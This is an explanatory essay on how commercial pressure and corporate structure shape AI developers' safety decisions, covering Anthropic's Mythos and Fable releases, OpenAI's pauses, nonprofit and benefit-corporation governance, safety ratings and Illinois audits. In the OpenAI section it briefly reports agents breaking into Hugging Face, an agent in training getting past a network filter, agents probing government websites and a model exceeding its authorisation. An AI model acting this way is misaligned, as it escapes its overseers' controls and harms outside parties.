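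Peter Madsen's study of large US airlines from 1990 to 2007 suggests a different danger. Accidents were most frequent when airlines were hitting their profit targets, and less frequent when they missed or beat them by a lot, as Dawn (2015) reported. This resembles the finding that workers get hurt more often at firms that only just meet analysts' forecasts. Madsen counted accidents, while Gaba and Greve examined what senior managers did after one, so the two airline studies are compatible.

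If Gaba and Greve are right, the effect of commercial pressure on an AI developer depends on what its managers think could destroy the company. A plane crash is public, and passengers can choose another airline. Many AI failures are hard to see or hurt people who aren't customers, so managers may see falling behind a rival as the greater threat. Dario Amodei has said that if Anthropic sat on the sidelines, "we're just going to lose and stop existing as a company" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI*). OpenAI's Code Orange also fits this pattern, since the company's leaders responded to competition by setting a usage target. A visible disaster, or a law that could shut a developer down, might make a developer's survival depend on safety, as an airline's does.

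### Restricting Mythos and releasing Fable 5

In 2026 developers seem to have put safety ahead of sales in several decisions. How much each decision reveals about a company's priorities depends on what the company gave up.

Anthropic announced on 7 April that it would not make its Mythos model generally available. Instead, it offered the model through Project Glasswing to organisations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, thought the risks were credible and the extra time for defenders a reasonable trade-off. Anthropic stated in a footnote that the decision did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The four kinds of risk it assessed under that policy did not include cyberattacks.

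Anthropic gave up whatever the public would have paid for Mythos over about two months. *Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview with focus on cybersecurity* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the company also offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations. Free use costs a developer less than its list price, and Anthropic also earned revenue from partners, charging them $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) sent to the model and $125 per million tokens it wrote.

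Developers also have commercial reasons to restrict such a model. Calling it too dangerous to release advertises how capable it is. Large models also take a lot of computing power to run, and Anthropic was short of it later in the year. Stavros Gadinis, who directs the Berkeley Center for Law and Business, told NPR that the delay came "at a moment when they felt they were leading the pack". This doesn't show that the stated reason was false, but it does mean that Anthropic may have given up fairly little by restricting the model.

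On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, the version for vetted partners, so its safety depends heavily on the added safeguards. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), these safeguards pass risky requests on subjects such as hacking and biology to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model. Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the company was releasing the model because it felt more confident in its safeguards. Anthropic had tested them internally and had outsiders attack them.

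The release was also good for business. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that it came just over a week after Anthropic filed confidentially for its stock market listing, and that Fable 5 cost twice as much to use as Opus 4.8. The timing suggests a commercial motive, but only weakly, since Anthropic had said in April that it wanted to release models of this class once it had better safeguards. The safeguards also had a commercial downside. Early data showed that up to 5% of sessions included answers from Opus, the weaker model, and Penn conceded that some of the blocked requests would be harmless.

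On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company disabled both models for all customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026) linked the order to a jailbreak, a method of getting past a model's safeguards. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

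The suspension three days after release suggests that officials trusted the safeguards less than Anthropic did, though because the order was about foreigners, it may also have reflected concerns about national advantage. The original Mythos was still available only to selected partners in November.

### OpenAI's pauses and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's pauses followed failures. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused for two weeks some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

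On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and sent queries to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. It promised to resume only when confident it had added enough safeguards. The Associated Press instead tied this pause to incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites.

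On 28 September, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release publicly in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

Outsiders can't easily judge how much these decisions cost. The August pauses probably cost OpenAI little in sales, since it began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after it lifted the hold on its largest run. Engineers can also use chips left idle by a pause for other work. Shelving GPT-6.1 was probably more expensive, although OpenAI still had a flagship model less than a month old to sell.

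OpenAI also had commercial reasons to be careful. Businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions, and another break-in would have brought lawsuits and more attention from regulators. But OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 without a comfortable lead, as Anthropic had launched a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, only six days before the Journal's report. The decision is therefore somewhat stronger evidence of restraint under competition than the restriction of Mythos.

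### Promises that depend on rivals

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pausing if it lacked adequate safeguards for a dangerous model. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. In an interview published about a week earlier, Amodei had described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said Anthropic's safety work made it even harder to bear.

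Part of Anthropic's argument is that a pause hands the lead to less careful rivals. A developer that falls behind also loses influence over laws and industry habits, and can no longer study the most capable models. Honesty is another consideration, because if Anthropic would have broken the old pledge under pressure, outsiders are better off knowing that in advance.

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to remain more protective than the other developer.

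The reasoning is that withholding a dangerous ability prevents little harm once it is available elsewhere. This is partly right, but a second unsafe model still adds risk. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of getting past the safeguards on each of two models, the chance of getting past at least one is 19%. OpenAI's conditions are meant to prevent this added risk, though the company itself decides whether it has met them.

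Critics reply that a pledge to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, which is exactly when these exceptions apply. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against catastrophic AI risks, called such changes "moving the goalposts", according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

The exceptions can also reinforce each other. Suppose three developers are a month apart, and each will pause only if it leads by six months. Then none of them has to pause, even if all three think everyone should. If one relaxes its safeguards in response to a rival, the others can treat its next release as a reason to relax theirs.

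Six weeks after weakening its pledge, Anthropic held back its Mythos model when no rule required it to, so it was evidently still willing to delay a release. But it believed it was ahead at the time, which is when the new policy still leaves room for a pause. The case gives little information about what Anthropic would do if it were level with a rival.

### Calls to slow down together

A developer that fears losing its lead could promise to slow down if its rivals do the same. Amodei moved towards this on 12 September 2026 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for other developers. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's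 commitment.

Others were less willing. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, though he said Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security concerns. Later that month, President Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

Outside evaluators might help developers trust one another, because each could learn whether the others were keeping their promises. But giving evaluators access doesn't slow development. Coordinating the pace is a more demanding commitment, and it requires developers to agree on what to limit, by how much, and what happens to a company that cheats.

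According to NPR, METR concluded in November that Anthropic's AI capabilities were improving at about twice the previous rate. METR's researchers estimated that most of the acceleration now came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research, and they found no clear bottleneck that would slow it. Faster progress gives evaluators less time to examine each advance before the next one arrives. It doesn't prove that Anthropic has ignored its own advice, because the company could still slow its releases while progress in the laboratory speeds up.

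On listing day, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary over safety, regardless of business or political pressure. His promise made no exception for a close race, but the February policy makes one. Anthropic could remove the conflict by writing the stronger promise into its framework.

The best evidence that he will keep his promise about political pressure is the dispute with the Pentagon, in which Anthropic kept its restrictions and accepted serious commercial damage. There is no equally good evidence yet for business pressure. A clear test would be whether Anthropic withheld a finished model for months while a rival sold an equally capable one.

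## Deciding who has the final say

Who makes the decision partly determines whether a developer would withhold a finished model while a rival sold a similar one. People can't measure safety well enough for founders to write a rule such as "release only below this level of risk" and let anyone apply it. Some founders therefore give power to people who gain little from a release, and rely on them to judge risks that no contract could specify in advance.

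### Why buyers trust nonprofits

The economic argument for this is much older than the AI industry. In *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980), the legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued that nonprofits have an advantage when buyers can't tell what they are getting. Someone who pays for famine relief in a distant country can't check whether the food arrived, so the owner of a relief business could keep the money. A nonprofit can't pay out any surplus it earns to the people who control it, so they gain less by cheating and donors have more reason to trust them.

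Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer built a model of this idea in *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001). A simplified version works as follows:

1. Buyers pay in advance for a product whose quality no contract can specify. Each unit of quality is worth 1 to them, and q units cost the seller ½q².
2. For each unit by which quality falls short of the promise, the founder suffers a loss of b, through guilt or damage to their reputation.
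3. The founder values each unit of profit at d. In an ordinary company d is 1. In a nonprofit it is lower, because the founder can enjoy the surplus only indirectly, for instance through a nicer office.
4. Once buyers have paid, the founder raises quality until d × q = b, so quality is b/d.

Suppose b is 0.4, and d is 0.5 in a nonprofit.

| | Ordinary company | Nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, and the price buyers will pay | 0.4 | 0.8 |
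| Profit | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Value of that profit to the founder | 0.32 | 0.24 |

A founder who chooses the nonprofit gives up 0.08 in the value of profit but avoids 0.16 in guilt, so even a fairly selfish founder might choose it.

Some evidence from nursing homes, where families can't easily judge the care, fits the model. Comondore, Devereaux and colleagues (2009) reviewed 82 studies of nursing home quality. Forty clearly favoured nonprofit homes, three favoured for-profit ones, and the rest were mixed. The two kinds of home may also differ in their residents and funding.

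The model's case for nonprofits is weaker for AI developers. A founder who doesn't care about quality (b = 0) will choose zero quality whether the firm is for-profit or nonprofit, so the nonprofit form only strengthens a concern that the founder already has. Buyers also pay extra only for quality that benefits them, and few customers would pay much more for a chatbot because it was less likely to harm strangers.

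Nonprofits also can't sell shares, which makes it hard for them to raise large sums. OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money for computing power. Investors and staff could profit from its success, up to a cap. In the model, letting them profit pushes d back towards 1, and at a d of 0.9, quality would be only 0.44.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

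OpenAI's nonprofit board still controlled the subsidiary. On 17 November 2023, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had the legal right to do so. They had no duty to increase shareholders' profits, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explained, and investors couldn't remove them.

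Altman was back within five days. Microsoft (OpenAI's main investor), venture capitalists and OpenAI's staff had pressed for his return. Nearly all of the company's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026). Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

The directors had legal power over OpenAI but very little practical power. They could fire Altman, but they couldn't make engineers come to work or investors provide more money. They also published almost none of their evidence, so employees who held shares had little reason to accept a decision that could make those shares worthless.

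It is unclear whether the dismissal was about safety. A law firm that OpenAI hired to review it concluded in 2024 that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry’s Risk* that safety was apparently at least part of the reason. Either way, a board with strong safety grounds for the dismissal would have faced the same threats from staff and investors.

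Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter compare OpenAI's directors with those of the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed that independent directors, who chose their own successors, could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In July 2021 they announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract. Several US states sold Unilever securities in response. In 2022, against the directors' wishes, Unilever gave the licensee what it needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories Israel controls.

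Critics usually worry that people appointed to protect a mission will give in to investors. Fried and Reiter argue that they can also do too much, hurting investors and their own cause at once. At OpenAI, Altman stayed, and several of the researchers most concerned about safety later left. But two cases are not much evidence, and nobody knows what would have happened if either board had done nothing. (Fried was also an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper.)

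### The law on public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation can sell shares and pay dividends, so it can raise far more money than a nonprofit. But it lacks the ban on distributing profits that, in Hansmann's theory, makes a nonprofit trustworthy. Anthropic and the main OpenAI company are both Delaware public benefit corporations.

Delaware law doesn't specify how much weight directors must give to shareholders' returns, the people the company affects, and the company's stated public benefit. Directors meet their duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board could probably defend releasing a model now, adding safeguards, or waiting.

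At least every two years, the company must send its shareholders a statement on its public benefit. It must give the board's objectives, the standards the board has adopted for measuring progress, and facts about how well the company has met those objectives. Because the board picks the standards, an AI developer could measure progress by the number of safety papers it publishes or the number of people who use its free product. The law doesn't require the company to hire an outside auditor or publish the statement, though a company can add these duties to its charter.

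Only shareholders can sue directors for failing to balance the three interests. In a listed company, they must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, $2 million buys about 24,100 shares. Someone hurt by a model would have to sue under another law, such as product liability.

The law is this loose partly because it covers egg producers and shoe makers as well as AI developers, and no single measure of public benefit would suit them all. Companies that have already listed in this form, or converted to it after listing, have had very different experiences.

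| Company | Became a listed public benefit corporation | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Laureate Education (universities) | 2017 | It sold most of its universities within about four years and returned much of the money to shareholders |
| Vital Farms (eggs) | 2020 | Customers sued in 2021 over its claims about how hens were treated, using consumer law |
| Veeva (software for drug companies) | 2021, by converting | About 99% of shareholders' votes favoured the change, and it stayed highly profitable |
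| Allbirds (shoes) | 2021 | It lost over 90% of its market value in three years as its business shrank |

These results mostly reflect ordinary business conditions. The legal form evidently allows a company to make money, and it didn't stop Laureate from selling most of what it owned. None of the four had to decide whether to give up its main product to avoid risking a catastrophe, so their results are weak evidence of how an AI developer would behave.

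Ordinary shareholders elect the directors of most public benefit corporations and can replace those who sacrifice too much profit. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this corporate form lets directors legally balance public and private interests but doesn't make them directly accountable to anyone except shareholders. Both Anthropic and OpenAI therefore let another body choose directors.

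### OpenAI since October 2025

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI converted its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth roughly $130 billion, and a right to more shares if the company's value rises enough. Microsoft held about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation has a special right to appoint and remove all the company's directors, so its control doesn't depend on the size of its stake.

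The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have challenged the conversion. They agreed not to oppose it on several conditions, including these:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, and not shareholders' returns.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order the company to reduce a risk or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own thresholds.
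- The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not the company's, although he can attend the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors who are not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must notify the attorneys general before it makes major changes to its governance.

The condition on directors is much stricter than ordinary public benefit law because it bars them from weighing shareholders' interests on safety questions. But directors still have to decide which questions are about safety. A launch date affects both safety and revenue, and directors who treat it as a commercial matter can consider profit.

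Fried told Gioino that the new arrangement constrains the people charged with protecting the mission no more than the old one did in 2023. He sees little danger of drastic action soon, since Altman selected the current board and nearly every Foundation director also sits on it, but he worries about their successors. People who want more safety may worry more about the present, because directors who serve on both boards would be overseeing themselves. Fried also thinks OpenAI might ask the attorneys general to loosen the agreement if its structure makes it hard to sell shares at a good price.

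The committee's veto will be easier to judge if the committee ever blocks a release that management wants. OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would be evidence of the veto's strength only if the committee had insisted on shelving the model against management's wishes.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it money in its early years, argued in court that its leaders had betrayed its founding purpose by turning it into a business. A federal jury ruled against him on 18 May 2026, after former directors testified that Altman had misled them, and the new structure stayed in place. The attorneys general can still enforce their conditions, but they are elected officials with many other duties, and they depend heavily on what OpenAI tells them.

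### Anthropic's trustees and founders

During the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic's investors and clients asked its general counsel, Brian Israel, whether the same thing could happen at Anthropic. He told them it couldn't, according to TIME. Anthropic had given the power to elect some of its directors to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to have five trustees with no financial stake in the company. Under the terms in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would at first elect one of five directors, and eventually three. A large enough majority of shareholders could overrule the trustees.

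Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch". Fried thinks it makes the arrangement workable, because trustees who know investors can dismiss them will avoid extreme decisions. But the threat of dismissal also makes trustees less able to resist investors when it matters.

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 changed who holds this power. The company now has five classes of shares, each with different rights.

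| Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects some directors, as described below, but generally has no other vote |
| The seven founders | One share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Public investors | One vote per share, together making up the other 49.9% |
| Employees other than founders | Special shares with votes on a few matters |
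| Business partners such as Google and Amazon | Generally none |

NPR reports that the Trust appoints four of the seven directors, while others report three. Under the prospectus, the Trust elects three directors by itself and nominates a fourth, who also needs the approval of a committee that the founders will probably control. The other three seats depend on the founders' votes. Similarly, thezvi called one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the rest.

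The difference matters in a dispute. Suppose the committee has rejected the nominee for the seventh seat, leaving it empty, and the Trust's three directors want to delay a model but the other three don't. The vote to delay ties and therefore fails, so managers can go ahead unless they needed the board's approval. Anthropic announced in April that directors appointed by the Trust had become a majority of the board. Kingston, a business ethics professor, wrote in an online discussion that the Trust "kinda" elects a majority.

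The Trust also can't dismiss the chief executive directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. It would have to replace directors, who would then have to dismiss him. This could be an effective threat over months, but might be too slow to stop a release planned for next week.

The Trust's members in October 2026 included its chair, the global health leader Neil "Buddy" Shah; the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke; and the national security expert Richard Fontaine. The physicist Christopher Stubbs joined that month, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*. thezvi thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The board's safety and risk committee consists of the chief executive of the drug company Novartis and a former White House official, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful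 AI?* These people may be good at questioning managers, but they depend on specialists to interpret the test results.

The founders have more day-to-day power. Each has one vote on how to use their joint special share, so four of them can direct 50.1% of the company's general votes. Going by the shareholdings in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, they own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, or roughly an eighth of the company. The special share keeps 50.1% of the votes even if Anthropic issues more stock. That share will expire after most of the founders have left, and the Trust will then have the most influence over the board.

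Anthropic argues that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. They left OpenAI together over how to develop AI, they understand the technology, and they have pledged 80% of their equity to charity. Public investors can't vote them out after a bad quarter. Anthropic also warned investors that this arrangement could lead to decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term, so shareholders can't easily claim they expected profit to come first.

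The Trust protects the mission from investors but not from the founders, which weakens this argument. Dissolving the Trust now takes the approval of all seven founders and a majority vote of shareholders. Roberto Tallarita, the Harvard law professor, told NPR that if trustees wanted to hold back an advanced model for a couple of months of extra tests, founders and employees could combine to "neutralize their control rights". Stavros Gadinis, of Berkeley, noted that the Trust and the founders had agreed about delaying Mythos. That decision therefore doesn't show who would win if they disagreed.

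Two features of the rules make Tallarita's scenario less likely. First, any one of the seven founders can block the dissolution of the Trust by refusing to join the others. If each founder independently had an 80% chance of agreeing to dissolve it, all seven would agree only 21% of the time. Close colleagues rarely decide independently, so the real chance would be higher. Second, according to thezvi, the employees' special votes depend almost entirely on how many shares each employee has pledged to charity. If those votes count towards dissolving the Trust, they will come mostly from people who would keep less of any gain in the share price.

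The founders' veto also prevents outside investors from dismissing the trustees on their own, so Fried's reason for trusting the old arrangement mostly no longer applies. Trustees now have less to fear from investors and more reason to stay on good terms with the founders. This could make Anthropic safer if the founders remain cautious, but the Trust would be a weak check on them if they changed their minds.

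### Testing a structure

Anyone judging a developer's structure can ask who could stop a release, what evidence they would have, what they would personally lose by stopping it, and who could remove them.

| | OpenAI's directors in 2023 | OpenAI's safety committee now | Anthropic's trustees now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can they stop a release? | Yes, by majority vote | Yes, by direct order | Only by replacing directors |
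| What evidence do they have? | Mostly what managers told them | The company's safety information, which they have a right to see | Mostly what the company gives them |
| What would it cost them? | Their seats, as it turned out | Possibly their seats | Probably no money, but perhaps the Trust |
| Who can remove them? | In law, only other directors | The Foundation's board | The founders and shareholders together, by dissolving the Trust |

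OpenAI's committee has the strongest formal power to stop a release, but most of the people who can remove its members also run the company's board. Anthropic's trustees are harder to remove but cannot directly stop a release. Anthropic's founders matter more than its trustees, and stopping a release could be expensive for the founders. Each owns about $20 billion of stock, so a 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them $1 billion, or $200 million counting only the stock they would keep after their charity pledge.

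A developer could make a veto more effective without redesigning the whole company. It could give the people who hold the veto their own technical staff and direct access to test results, pay them a fixed fee, and appoint them for long terms that managers can't cut short. It could also hold drills, as power stations do for emergencies. The veto holders would order a real but minor release to stop for a week, without warning managers, and outside observers would record whether engineers obeyed and how quickly. OpenAI's directors discovered how little practical power they had only after they dismissed the chief executive in November 2023, and a drill would have been a much less disruptive way to find out.

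## Judging a developer from outside

Customers, investors and regulators can't hold drills inside a developer, so most of them judge it by what it publishes or by ratings that others compile from the same material. In October 2026, some outside researchers also began to get access similar to an employee's, and one US state will require audits from 2028.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is one of the most detailed ratings. Its summer edition grades nine companies in six domains, using 37 indicators such as whether outsiders tested a model before release. The institute produced the grades in four steps:

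1. Its staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026, mostly from public documents, and sent each company a survey. Five of the nine answered.
2. Seven outside experts reviewed the evidence, each grading only the domains they knew about.
3. Within a domain, reviewers gave each indicator whatever weight they thought it deserved, then gave the company a single letter grade.
4. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades to get a score for each domain, and averaged the six domain scores to get an overall score.

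An A is worth 4 points, a B 3, a C 2 and a D 1, and a plus or minus changes the grade by 0.3.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
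| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Meta comes fourth overall, but in the current harms domain alone it would rank below Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, two Chinese developers. That domain combines benchmark scores with a company's record of real incidents. One reviewer criticised Meta's record on children's safety, which had led to a $375 million jury finding. Reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud did better than expected on benchmarks. A parent might reasonably care more about this domain than about the other five.

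Moving Z.ai above Meta overall would still take a large change in the weights. Going by the published figures, current harms would have to make up roughly 40–50% of the total instead of a sixth. The order of the top three is even more stable. Anthropic has or shares the best letter grade in every domain, and OpenAI's grades are never below Google DeepMind's, so almost any weights would leave the three in the same order.

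Small differences in the scores mean very little. Z.ai leads Alibaba Cloud by 0.01, even though its letter grades are the same in five domains and worse in governance, so its lead must come from decimals that are not shown in the letter grades. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company from D to D+, the domain score rises by 0.06 and the overall score by 0.01, so one reviewer's choice between adjacent grades could have decided fifth place. The institute gives OpenAI's 2.28 a C in its table and a C+ in its text, because the score is only 0.02 short of the boundary.

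The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This may help reviewers be frank, but readers can't tell whether a C means all the reviewers gave a C or half gave a B and half a D.

The institute admits that it can't verify companies' claims and often can't distinguish bad practice from secrecy. A developer that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it may look no better than one that protects them badly. The index may also undervalue safety culture, such as whether engineers feel able to delay a launch, because there are few documents about it to grade.

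OpenAI had the highest score for risk assessment, based on evidence up to 3 June. The next month, its agents broke into Hugging Face during one of OpenAI's own tests. The score depends mostly on how widely a company tests and whether it lets outsiders take part, so the break-in doesn't prove that the score was wrong. But it shows that a high score for testing doesn't guarantee that a company can run its tests safely.

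Some people object to the graders. Axios noted that the Future of Life Institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. One of them, David Krueger, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment the institute published with the results. The choice of indicators partly reflects these views. One indicator for information sharing is whether a company endorsed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it would be safe and controllable, though a company could share a lot about its work and still oppose a ban.

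Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises developers who publish their models' weights, because their customers can add whatever safety controls they need. This may explain some of its low grades. But a company that publishes weights can also publish a safety framework, which Mistral hadn't done.

### Other ratings of AI companies

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, rates developers' published safety frameworks. In July 2025 it gave Anthropic 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%, and it rated none of them above "weak". The Safety Index also puts Anthropic and OpenAI first for their frameworks, but the two ratings aren't independent, because the Future of Life Institute took its indicators for this domain from SaferAI, which also shared its evidence.

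Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on how much they disclose about, for example, their training data and computing power. In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored 95 out of 100, xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14, and the average was about 40. A high score doesn't mean a company's models are safe, because a developer can openly describe a dangerous practice.

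In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues examined whether 16 companies had publicly shown that they were keeping promises made to the Biden administration in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. The companies did worst on their promise to secure model weights, for which 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero meant the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, so some of these companies may have kept the promise without saying how.

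All four assessments found that most developers disclose too little and fall well short of what the raters want. xAI did badly in each of the three that covered it. The assessments differ on which developer is best, which is unsurprising because they measure different things. A weakness of all four is that a company could do well by writing excellent documents, even if it ignored them.

### Disagreement among sustainability ratings

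Investors have faced this problem for longer with ratings of companies' environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ratings of the same 924 companies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 38% to 71% and averaged 54%. Credit ratings, which estimate the chance that a borrower will default, have a correlation of 99%. The ESG agencies agreed least about governance, with an average correlation of 30%.

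To find out why, Berg and colleagues sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as labour practices. They then estimated how each agency combined its category scores into a rating, and calculated how much of the disagreement came from each source.

| Source of disagreement | Share | Example from ESG ratings | A possible equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases | One rater counts the outsiders who tested a model, another asks whether they could publish their findings |
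| Scope | 38% | Only one agency considers lobbying | Only one rater considers military use |
| Weight | 6% | One agency gives labour practices more weight than another does | One rater gives current harms more weight than another does |

Weights accounted for very little of the disagreement, although people who dislike a rating often complain about them. Raters of AI companies would probably agree more if they settled how to measure outside testing than if they settled how much it should count.

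Berg and colleagues also found that an agency that scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. After they controlled for the company and the category, this "rater effect" explained 15% of the variation in category scores. Reviewers of AI companies may do the same. Anthropic leads the Safety Index in five of six domains, either because it is better at most things or because reviewers who like the company grade it generously in every domain. The institute could help people tell which by releasing each reviewer's grades without their names.

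Better measurement would reduce the disagreement but probably not end it. In a later summary of *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg (2025) expects ESG ratings to keep diverging because, unlike credit ratings, they have no single measurable outcome. Safety ratings don't have one either. A government could impose a standard rating, but Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) argue that standardising ESG ratings would "set in stone an imperfect measure", which companies could then manipulate. They still find some useful information in the existing ratings. People judging an AI developer can therefore learn from several ratings, especially if they look at the domains they care about and not just the overall score.

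### Safety audits and financial audits

Raters mostly grade what a company discloses, while auditors can demand to see what it hasn't disclosed. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits of companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and hire an independent auditor each year to check their compliance.

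California and New York have laws similar to Illinois's but without the audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, so the Illinois audits may face a challenge before they begin.

The Act covers only part of what people mean by safety. A catastrophic risk must involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so auditors needn't examine bias or most harms to individual users. They also needn't examine most military uses, because lawful activity by the federal government doesn't count.

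| | Financial audit of a listed US company | Illinois safety audit |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Accounting rules that the company didn't write | Mainly the developer's own framework and the Act's disclosure rules |
| Access | The company's financial records | All materials reasonably necessary, though the developer can forbid notes and copies |
| Independence | No financial interest in the client, and a ban on selling it most kinds of consulting | No financial interest in either direction, and no payment that depends on the result |
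| Liability | Investors can sue the auditor, and regulators can fine or ban it | The Act's penalties fall on the developer |

The biggest difference is in the standards. An Illinois auditor will mostly check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with a vague framework will pass more easily. The Act requires auditors to use "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but AI safety has few of these so far. A developer can also rewrite its framework, as several have done with their pause pledges, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Still, the Act lets the state fine a developer for breaking its framework, so the framework is more than a voluntary promise.

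The Act is stronger on access because developers must give auditors unredacted versions of everything they publish under it. Auditors must also assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have enough power to carry it out. An audit could reveal that managers routinely ignore a safety officer, which the Safety Index would probably miss.

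The public will see much less than the auditor. The developer can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and it gives the state the redacted version. The developer must keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see it.

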